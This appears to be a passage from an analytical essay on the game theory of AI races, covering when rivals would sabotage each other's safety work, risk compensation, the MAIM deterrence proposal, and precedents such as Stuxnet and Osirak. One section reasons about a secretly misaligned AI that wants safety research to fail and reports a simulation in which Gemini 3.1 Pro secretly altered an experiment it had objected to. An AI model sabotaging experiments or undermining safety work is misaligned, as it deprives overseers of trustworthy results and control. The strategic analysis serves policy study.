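Even in the bottom row, B gains only 2.5 by undoing A's safety work, but it gains at least 145 by stopping the project. B would also gain far more than 2.5 by overtaking A. With *K* in the follower's payoff, the leader's advantage over the follower becomes π(*V* + *K*) − *I*, where *I* is the payoff lost by deploying. This advantage is 138.5 if π is 0.9, *V* is 5 and *I* is 1. Fear of domination therefore gives B a strong reason to race or to stop A, but only a weak reason to make A's system unsafe. B would attack the safety work only if it could neither stop A nor overtake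 it, and if it would lose less than 2.5 from the attack and any retaliation combined.

A government is the actor most likely to be harmed more if a rival keeps control of its AI (*K*) than if the rival loses control (*D*). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival's powerful AI threatens a state's survival in either case. If both outcomes are equally bad, *K* equals *D*, and the state doesn't care how safe the rival's system is, only that the project stops. This fits the paper's proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

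Hendrycks and colleagues also use the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to explain why officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan means that *K* is larger than *D*, but a much smaller *K* is enough to justify accepting that risk. Suppose an official can either lose to a rival whose system is perfectly safe, or win a race with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If *D* is 100, the official should race if *K* is above 20, even if victory brings no other benefit. An official with a *K* of 50 would therefore race and still want the rival's safety work to succeed.

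*K* is also an average over what the winner might do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination, and add that a state with that much power might choose not to interfere much with others. If B would lose 300 under domination and nothing otherwise, and thinks domination is 30 per cent likely, *K* is 90, which is less than a *D* of 100.

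Some people would put *K* above *D* because they think permanent tyranny is worse than extinction. Others might do so because they doubt that losing control would be very serious, but they usually also think it unlikely, so they should see little point in attacking safety work. For example, if *K* is 150, and B puts *D* at 20 and thinks that A's safety work only raises π from 0.99 to 0.995, B gains 0.65 by sabotaging that work.

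The condition is much easier to meet when A's failure would not hurt B. If A's chatbot leaks its users' private messages, some of them may switch to B's. B then gains from the failure, so *D* is negative for B and it would rather A's product were unsafe. Commercial rivalry can therefore make a company hope for small accidents at its competitor, as long as customers and regulators don't blame the whole industry. This doesn't mean the company would welcome a catastrophe that harmed its own staff.

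### Safety work that makes the rival faster

If safety work lets A deploy sooner, B may lose more from the lost time than it gains in safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues of how competitors trade safety against performance. In the model, a safety breakthrough lowers the risk of any given system. A company can keep its planned system and benefit from the lower risk, or build a more powerful system and accept the old risk. The second choice is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A company in a close race has a strong reason to do this, and competition can eliminate the whole safety benefit of the breakthrough.

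A company that is already building the most powerful system it can cannot respond to the breakthrough by adding more power, so the breakthrough makes its system safer. B should expect to gain more from helping a reckless leader than from helping a fairly careful one, who may use the extra safety to build a more powerful system.

Safety improvements could even raise total risk. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that risk compensation will weaken or reverse their benefit when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice, because such a rise depends on two restrictive assumptions in the model of Trager and colleagues.

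Current AI offers possible examples. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes them more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents methods for reading and steering what happens inside a model, warns that such work could make people worry less about deceptive AI and so encourage developers or countries to race harder. Neither measures the size of the effect.

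In Gan's illustrative model, three companies race through the period in which AI takes over AI research, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes that figure from a published scenario and does not present it as a forecast. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and no company changed its pace, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. But the companies respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, which shortens the period from 18 months to about 17, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

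Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress can slow the race. In their model, a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed of development. Suppose that if both firms raced, their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and the risk of disaster would be a constant 3 per cent a year. If *g* is 0.5, firms that stay at the threshold give up 5 percentage points of growth a year to avoid that risk, so they would do better by racing. If *g* is 0.8, they give up only 2 points, so both prefer restraint. Restraint still isn't guaranteed, because mutual racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances.

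The two models differ because every level of capability carries some risk in Gan's, so better safety makes extra speed less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can advance without risk up to the threshold, so they give up less by holding back when safety progresses faster. In both models, though, a firm faces less risk of catastrophe when safety improves.

What B might lose is its chance of winning. Suppose a breakthrough raises A's chance of keeping control from 0.90 to 0.95, but also lets A finish a month sooner, which cuts B's chance of finishing first from 0.3 to 0.2. B's own system would stay under control with probability 0.9, deploying it would cost 1, and *D* is 100. Leaving *K* out, the results are:

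| Value of AGI to the winner | B's payoff without A's breakthrough | B's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8.95 | −5.3 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 11.8 |

B loses from the breakthrough if AGI is worth more than about 46. B would then have a reason to obstruct A's safety work, but it might do better to copy that work, which would make its own system safer and faster too.

### Safety work that is also capability work

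Some methods make a system both safer and more capable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Writing out the reasoning improves the model's performance and makes it easier for people to oversee. If A developed such a method, B could lose in the same way as in the last table, because the method would bring A closer to winning.

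It can be hard to tell how much a method improves safety rather than general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that researchers can raise a model's score on a safety measure by making the model more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) tests for this by comparing many chat models' safety benchmark scores with a measure of their general capability. When the two rise together, a better safety score may reflect little more than greater capability. B could therefore have reason to fear what A calls safety research, because it might mainly make A's system more powerful.

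*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* advises safety researchers to avoid work that also advances general capabilities. Following that advice would remove this reason for B to interfere, but A is more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves its product. Publishing a method that serves both purposes would also reduce B's reason to interfere. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead of the others, so a discovery by A would not lower B's chance of winning.

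### Findings that threaten the rival

Sometimes B fears what A's researchers will discover, even though it doesn't mind A's system becoming safer. Suppose the researchers show that a training method used at both projects produces systems that hide their own mistakes, and a regulator orders everyone to retrain. If B loses 8 from the delay and gains only 5 from the lower risk of catastrophe, it would have preferred the finding to stay secret. If *D* were 200 instead of 100, B would gain 10 from the lower risk and would welcome the finding.

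Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of AI regulation expect it to protect established companies and their profits. If the critics are right, such findings threaten a small follower more than a leader that can withstand the delay. The effect also depends on how regulators respond to a finding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits, but Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. A bad audit under the accord might embarrass B without slowing it down.

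In this case B wants to stop A from publishing. It would not mind if A quietly corrected its own system, so it has no reason to sabotage A's experiments. It might threaten to sue A or try to discredit the researchers. Once the finding is public, threatening the researchers can only discourage future publications, and may draw more attention to this one.

### An AI that needs safety research to fail

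Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the common worry that a badly designed AGI would seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal. If project B's AI were secretly misaligned in this way, successful safety work at project A could ruin its plans. B's developers could use A's methods to discover their AI's goals, or A's safely controlled AI could help people stop B's.

The condition on *K* and *D* still applies, but they now stand for the AI's own losses. Suppose the AI would lose 60 if A's system stayed under control and 20 if that system escaped and became a competitor. Raising A's chance of keeping control from 0.90 to 0.95 would lower the AI's expected payoff from −56 to −58. If the AI expected the escaped system to be an ally, it would have an even stronger reason to want A's safety work to fail. A human follower would need unusual preferences or beliefs to want this,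 but a misaligned AI could want it just to avoid being caught.

The same AI would usually face a greater threat from B's own safety team, which can inspect it directly. Its sabotage should therefore appear within its own project first, as it did in the simulation where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it had objected to.

### Aim and side effect

B can damage A's safety work without meaning to. If B hires away A's best safety researchers with higher pay to improve its own system, A's system may become less safe. If B disables A's data centre to delay the final training run, it also stops A's safety experiments because, as Gan notes, safety and capability research use the same chips. Losing chips might hurt safety more than capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether safety or performance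 improves faster as computing power grows.

Such side effects can be bad for B. Suppose A plans fifteen weeks of training followed by five weeks of safety work, and B's sabotage sets A's training back four weeks. If A accepts the delay, B gains four weeks and A's system is as safe as before. But A might keep its deadline and cut the safety work to one week. If five weeks would have given a 0.9 chance of keeping control, Tan's formula for the benefit of safety research gives only 0.37 after one week. With *D* at 100 and *K* at zero, B's expected loss as the follower rises from 10 to 63. B therefore needs to be fairly sure that an attack will delay or stop A, and won't just lead A to cut its safety work.

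The damage alone does not reveal which aim B had. B's behavior after A has halted its capability work but kept its safety team running is more informative. If B wanted to stop the race, it has no reason to go on attacking at that point, so if it continues to threaten the safety team, it probably wants the safety work itself to fail.

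## Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

If B only wants A's project to stop, threatening A might achieve this with less effort than attacking. The best-known plan for such threats between states is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it finishes, and that a state that foresees this will not try. They think the United States and China are already in this position and want both governments to manage it deliberately.

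The argument has five premises:

1. A rival's bid for AI dominance threatens a state's survival, whether or not the rival keeps control of its system.
2. The state can see the bid coming.
3. It can disable the project in time.
4. It would dare to do so.
5. The rival knows all this and therefore stops.

The first four premises would only explain why states attack each other's projects. The fifth is what makes the threat a deterrent.

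### Why a state would want the project stopped

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A state that kept control of the resulting AI might learn to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, and so escape nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion at full speed would probably lead to that loss of control.

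In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, think it could probably steal an American model, and expect nuclear arsenals to remain usable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. As with the three-week lead discussed earlier, this depends on how much automation speeds up the research. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, adds that stealing a model is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

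Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a recursion also makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate others. This weakens the reason to fear domination, but it gives rivals another reason to want the project stopped. The first premise is therefore fairly secure, because it requires only one of the two dangers to be serious, whereas the case for racing depends on domination.

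### How likely the sabotage has to be

Suppose A would gain *G* = 10 by finishing its project, lose *C* = 5 if B disabled it, and neither gain nor lose anything by stopping voluntarily. Let *x* be the chance that B detects the project and disables it in time. A's expected value from continuing is 10(1 − *x*) − 5*x*, so A stops only if *x* is above *G*/(*G* + *C*), or about 0.67.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 all have to hold for the sabotage to happen. If B has a 0.9 chance of seeing the bid in time, a 0.9 chance of deciding to attack and a 0.8 chance of succeeding, *x* is 0.65 and A carries on. If the three chances are equal, each has to be above 0.87 for A to be deterred.

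The threshold also changes with what A expects to lose:

| What A expects | *x* must be above |
|---|---|
| The basic case | 0.67 |
| A loses only 1 if B disables the project | 0.91 |
| B also attacks other things A values, so that A loses 30 | 0.25 |
| B will build in secret if A stops, which costs A 2 | 0.80 |
| A can rebuild after an attack, and this later chance is worth 5 | Even certain sabotage is not enough |

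The second row reflects an objection by Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The objection is that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, since either way it ends up without the project. If so, *C* includes little more than wasted money.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, explains the difference between the second and third rows. Deterrence by denial is a threat to make the project fail, while deterrence by punishment is a threat to make the state worse off even if the project succeeds. Abecassis thinks sabotage could only delay a project, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

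Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because it can push A towards safer methods. The same illustration supports them if slower research under close human supervision is worth 6 to A and B would leave it alone. A then prefers this research to a recursion once *x* is above 0.27, so a threat far too unreliable to stop A's project could still change how A runs it.

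The fourth row shows why the deterrence has to be mutual. A has less reason to stop if it can't also hold B back.

### Seeing the bid in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would be watching for the wrong signs of progress. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but a project can also advance through better algorithms, which are much harder to see from outside. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed relatively little computing power. Each side would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and would have good reason to spread false information about its own progress.

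Missed threats and false alarms are both dangerous. The United States might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack. Suppose one in ten of country A's large projects is a real bid for dominance. Country B's intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of the real bids, but also wrongly flag 20 per cent of the other projects. Only a third of the projects they flag would then be real bids.

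False alarms also weaken the deterrent. If A has a 20 per cent chance of losing 5 even when it holds back, the threshold for *x* rises from 0.67 to 0.73. If B would sabotage A whatever A did, as in a single round of Root's model, the threat cannot deter A, because A gains nothing by holding back.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race rather than MAIM, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. MIRI finds the argument for using threats to obtain inspections circular, because B cannot credibly threaten to respond to violations that it needs the inspections to detect. B could perhaps avoid this problem by first basing its threats on something it can already see, such as the size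 of A's data centres.

#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is close to the last point at which anyone could react. If such a recursion took only days or weeks, a rival might not notice and respond before it ended. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months or years.

Automation also tends to increase gradually, so A can approach the line without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this process.

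Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory where AI does 90 per cent of the research may look the same from outside as one where AI does all of it. The example is therefore better evidence that a vague line can deter visible acts than that it can deter automating research.

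MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. B could monitor either of these more easily, but both sides would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI.

### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A state begins by spying on the project. It can then secretly interfere with the AI's training, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, or attack them physically. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Climbing one step at a time gives A a chance to back down and lets B find out whether milder measures work.

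To keep this stable, they recommend that states:

- make clear in advance what each step means and what would provoke it;
- develop better cyberattacks, so that they do not need missiles;
- build large data centres far from cities;
- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments;
- let rivals check that ordinary AI services are not part of a bid for dominance;
- agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972.

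The first two recommendations partly conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want A to understand every attack as a deliberate step on the ladder, but they also value attacks that A could mistake for an ordinary fault. If A blames a bug, it will repair the damage and continue without learning anything about B's resolve. Covert sabotage can delay A, but B probably has to reveal itself to deter A.

#### Whether sabotage gains enough time

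MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both projects. He had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of such games depend on what the players and organisers assume.

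Suppose A needs twelve months to finish its project, and every six months B destroys three months' worth of progress. A then finishes after eighteen months. The attacks can stop A from ever finishing only if each one destroys at least as much progress as A has made since the last. A six-month delay might still help B a great deal by giving it time to catch up or negotiate, but it would not be enough if B needed A's project to end.

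#### Hardened and dispersed projects

A could also make itself harder to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. B could attack during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that fortification would leave A with less to spend on research and would confirm its hostile intentions. This last point assumes that only an aggressor would fortify its project, but a state that merely feared sabotage would do the same.

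The spread of AI projects across several sites may be a bigger problem for MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms, chips and multi-site training methods to keep improving until a project no longer needs one enormous data centre. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the standoff to develop ways of checking each other's projects, and do not intend it to last for decades.

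Barnett and Scher point out that A's defences must be strong enough to keep its model from terrorists, but weak enough for B to see A's progress and interfere with it. The range between these limits may be narrow, because many of the same defences work against both terrorists and B. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if A's computer security became too good, B could enforce its threat only with missiles.

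### Whether a state would dare

B should attack only if it expects to gain more from stopping A than it expects to lose through retaliation. This means *yW* must be larger than *rQ*, where *W* is what B saves if the attack works, *y* is the chance that it works, *Q* is what B loses if there is retaliation, and *r* is the chance of retaliation.

For example, if *W* is 20, *y* is 0.8, *Q* is 50 and *r* is 0.3, B expects to gain 16 and lose 15, so an attack is barely worthwhile. If only one alarm in three is correct, the expected gain falls to about 5 and B should not attack. B should also not attack if there is even a 2 per cent chance that A will respond with nuclear weapons and B would lose 1,000 as a result.

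Wildeford and Delaney think this fear could make the threat empty. In a 2018 official review of its nuclear policy, the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

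Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially since officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a state would be more willing to take that risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

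This is a problem for premises 2 to 4 taken together. B becomes more willing to attack as the evidence gets stronger, but by then it has less time to act. Its chance of acting in time may therefore fall as its chance of daring to act rises, which makes it harder to raise both above 0.87.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. People in 1930 would have found mutual nuclear destruction absurd, and intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare attacks on it. This makes espionage and covert sabotage believable, but an agency that is willing to spy may not be willing to bomb. MIRI asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps no project had come close enough to the line, or perhaps governments did not accept the first premise. Covert sabotage might also have happened unnoticed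 by outsiders.

Fear could also make B attack too soon. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and so wants to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training an advanced system in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race would create such dangers even without MAIM, and that clear warnings would reduce them. They could be right on both points if the warnings worked, but a state that has publicly called certain research a reason for attack would also risk its reputation by doing nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to end in nuclear war.

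### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name MAIM imitates MAD, or mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The two work differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
| How easily states can see it | Usually easily | Perhaps not until too late |
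| When they respond | After the attack | Before the project finishes |
| What the response achieves | It punishes the attacker | It stops or delays the project |
| Whether weapons must survive a first strike | Yes | Not in order to disable a project |
| What happens if deterrence fails | Nuclear war | Sabotage, war, domination or loss of control |

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes MAD reliable, including a clear red line and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM depends on preemption. They compare it to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Sabotage can stop a rival's project even if the rival never finds out who was responsible.

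That is a good answer to the objection about attribution, but A may still retaliate. B may not dare to attack if A is likely to blame it, and if A is likely to blame another state instead, an innocent country may suffer for B's sabotage.

Tan draws a different contrast. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits can expect to survive, so he sets the value of waiting at about zero. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is above

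(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where π is now the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. *I* is the cost of acting and *D* the loss from a nuclear war. With *I* at 1, *D* at 100 and π at 0.5, the threshold is 102, and it rises to 202 if *D* doubles. In the race to AGI, Tan argues, there is no second strike, and *D* cancels out of the decision as described earlier.

Under MAIM, the follower can strike before the leader deploys its system, an option that Tan's model leaves out. If the follower has this option, *D* matters again. Suppose the leader's system has a 0.9 chance of staying under control, and that an attack would certainly work but would bring the follower an expected loss of 15 from retaliation. If *D* is 100, the follower expects to lose 10 by waiting, so it does better to wait. If *D* is 200, its expected loss from waiting rises to 20, and it does better to attack.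 A leader that foresees this has a reason to care about *D*.

Tan's point still applies if the follower notices too late. A nuclear power that misses the signs of an attack can retaliate afterwards, but nobody can prevent recursive self-improvement that has already produced a superintelligence. The follower could then threaten the leader only with weapons it already has. If James Fearon is right that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a nuclear arsenal, that threat would still have some deterrent value.

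### What the threat does to safety work

Nobody has yet done safety research under an openly declared threat of this kind, so most of the effects are inferred from how AI projects work. The main benefit is extra time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a stalemate would give researchers longer to find better ways of controlling AI, and governments longer to prepare. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium in a world of mutual sabotage threats, compared with high under either a national race or today's light regulation. But they rate the risk of war as high. All of these ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

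The extra time might be less useful than it sounds, because safety researchers could study only the systems that the stalemate allowed, and their methods might fail on stronger ones. Algorithms and chips would also keep improving. If these improvements doubled a given project's capability each year, a state that broke a three-year stalemate could advance eightfold almost at once.

Rivals might also build AI systems to outmanoeuvre each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that developers would then encourage power-seeking in their systems, one of the traits that safety researchers most want to prevent. They add that states would train AI to serve their own interests in any case, so the extra danger is uncertain.

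Secrecy would probably do more immediate harm. If A hides its data centres and research from B, it also hides them from independent experts who might notice a flaw. Its safety researchers may be unable to compare results with outsiders, or even with colleagues elsewhere in the project. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would reduce this problem only if A trusted the inspectors not to help B choose a target.

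Covert sabotage could make A's test results unreliable. Suppose A's safety team finds that a model has started to hide its mistakes. The cause could be the training method, an ordinary bug or interference by B. If the team wrongly blames B, it may restore an earlier version, which could undo recent safety training, and then train it in the same dangerous way. The team could also fail to recognize real sabotage, since an attack meant only to make a model less capable might make it less predictable in ways the tests do not cover.

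An open attack on a data centre can lead A to test less to keep its deadline, as in the previous section's example, and the threat of sabotage can have the same effect before any attack happens. Suppose that in each week before A finishes, B has a 6 per cent chance of finding and disabling the project. If A plans ten weeks of training and ten weeks of safety tests, *x* is 0.71 and, with the original payoffs of 10 and 5, A should stop. If A skips the tests, *x* is only 0.46 and A should go ahead, even if the greater risk of an accident cuts the value of finishing from 10 to 5.

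B can reduce this effect by attacking only certain kinds of capability work, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend when they tie the threat to intelligence recursion. A would then gain less by rushing its tests, because time spent testing would carry no extra risk of attack. But this works only if B can tell tests from training and A believes that it can. Otherwise A might still hurry, or B might suspect that A was using the tests as cover for training.

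## How rivals have behaved: contests, weapons programmes and simulated races

No race to superintelligence has finished yet, so the evidence on how rivals would treat each other has to come from other sources. Economists have studied sabotage between people competing for a prize, states have attacked each other's weapons programmes and the scientists working on them, and several groups have simulated the AI race in games.

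### Sabotage in contests

In economics, a contest is a competition for a prize in which the losers cannot recover the effort they spent. A contestant can improve her chances by working harder or by damaging a rival's work. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) review the research on such sabotage in *Sabotage in Contests*. The basic prediction is that people sabotage more when the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize is larger. For example, if an act of sabotage costs $1 and raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the gap is more than $50. In an AI race, the gap corresponds to how much better off the winner would be than the loser.

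Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested this with 336 students in Germany, in groups of one employer and three workers who played 30 rounds together. The employer decided the total pay and how unequally to divide it. Each worker then chose a level of effort, which raised her own output, and a level of sabotage from 0 to 50. Each unit of sabotage took one unit of output from each of the other two workers. The worker with the highest output, which also depended on luck, got the largest wage. Because sabotage cost money, selfish workers should have chosen none when pay was equal and 16 units when the pay gap was widest.

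In the basic version, average sabotage was 5.7 when pay was equal and 11.0 when it was unequal. Across the main versions, the widest pay gap raised sabotage by about 8 units, half of what the theory predicts. People therefore do more damage when there is more to win, but they also do some when they have nothing to gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe another experiment in which people on fixed pay harmed each other's results just to rank higher. National pride could similarly lead governments that care about being first to harm their rivals' work.

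Two changes reduced sabotage. The basic instructions had avoided the word "sabotage" and asked workers to choose "number A" and "number B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch described the situation as a job and called the harmful activity sabotage, its average level fell from 9.5 to 7.1. When they let all four players exchange messages instead, it fell to 4.4, partly because many groups agreed on high and equal pay. But messaging no longer reduced sabotage in the last round, as the model of Abraham and colleagues would predict.

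#### Who attracts sabotage

If one contestant is likely to beat everyone, the others gain little by damaging anyone else. Most of the studies that Chowdhury and Gürtler review find that the strongest contestants are sabotaged most. In one experiment with three-person contests, players who were ahead before the final round attracted the most sabotage, and players who expected this worked less hard early on. But a contestant may prefer to knock out a weak rival early, or to attack the weakest member of an opposing team if the whole team depends on that person.

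Close contests also seem to lead to more sabotage. In some British horse races, the better horses carry extra weight to even the field, and jockeys in these races bump or block each other more often. By this logic, the leading American AI companies, which are only weeks apart, would have more reason to sabotage each other than the United States and China have, though the companies also have much more to fear from the courts.

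A race with many contestants may be safer from sabotage than a race between two. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and an attack that would certainly eliminate A costs 30. If B is the only rival, B gains 60 from the attack. If A has three equally matched rivals, each gains only 20, which is less than the attack costs, so each would rather leave it to someone else. The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. One experiment found that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, but under its rules every act of sabotage hurt all opponents equally, so it could not test whether rivals leave an attack on one contestant to each other.

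One remedy is to hide who is ahead. In the three-person experiment, players who could not see this worked harder early on, because nobody knew whom to attack. This remedy conflicts with MAIM, which needs states to see each other's progress. If A is open enough for B to confirm that A is keeping its promises, B can also see when A has become worth attacking.

Retaliation can also deter sabotage, if victims know who harmed them. But Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe an experiment in which players could retaliate against retaliation, and some groups ended up in a destructive spiral. The same could happen with Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalating attacks, which assumes that each side will treat a small attack as a reason to stop.

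#### Attacks on a rival's reputation for quality

Of these experiments, a study by Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm comes closest to showing an attack on safety work. Contestants assessed each other's output, and many underrated their rivals. People who expected unfair assessments worked less. If AI companies had to certify each other's systems as safe, they would face the same temptation to underrate rivals, and a company that expected a bad mark regardless would have less reason to do safety work. Independent inspectors would avoid this problem.

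Outside laboratory experiments, rivals have usually preferred cheap, deniable ways to hinder each other. In the 1890s the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. At Microsoft, where managers ranked employees against each other, some engineers withheld information from colleagues.

The experiments are good evidence that people will damage a leader's work to win a prize, but they provide little evidence about extreme threats, where the damage might kill the saboteur. The students in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment earned an average of 19.40 euros for two hours, and sabotage was legal and anonymous. More importantly, no contestant could cause a disaster that also hurt the saboteur.

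### Attacks on weapons programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from building nuclear weapons. States have tried this kind of prevention several times, and it has usually delayed the programme without ending it.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. Israel said that bombing it after it started running could have spread radioactive material over the city. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower technical route to a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

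Syria reacted differently when Israel destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another. Syria had relied on North Korean help, which made the reactor hard to replace. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, and its silence may have made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage by software. It changed the speed of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm probably ruined about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

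In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon expects that a cyberattack by even a very capable AI could usually disable a rival's weapons only temporarily. He also sees a small benefit in the fear of hidden intrusions. If neither side can tell whether its own mistake or an enemy caused a failure, both should be less confident about starting any complicated operation. That uncertainty could make B hesitate to attack A's data centre, but it could also make A blame B for ordinary bugs.

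Threats have worked badly against countries that can hit back. Fearon points out that America's enormous advantage in weapons has not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop its nuclear programme. North Korea is poor and small, but its conventional missiles can easily reach Seoul, and it now has nuclear weapons as well. China could do far more damage than North Korea.

### Attacks on scientists

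Iran is also the nearest precedent for threatening a rival's researchers. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists linked to the nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist, survived a bomb in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later.

In November 2020 an attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the organiser of Iran's past weapons research. The attack did not weaken the government's resolve, and within a week Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the country to enrich uranium to a higher level.

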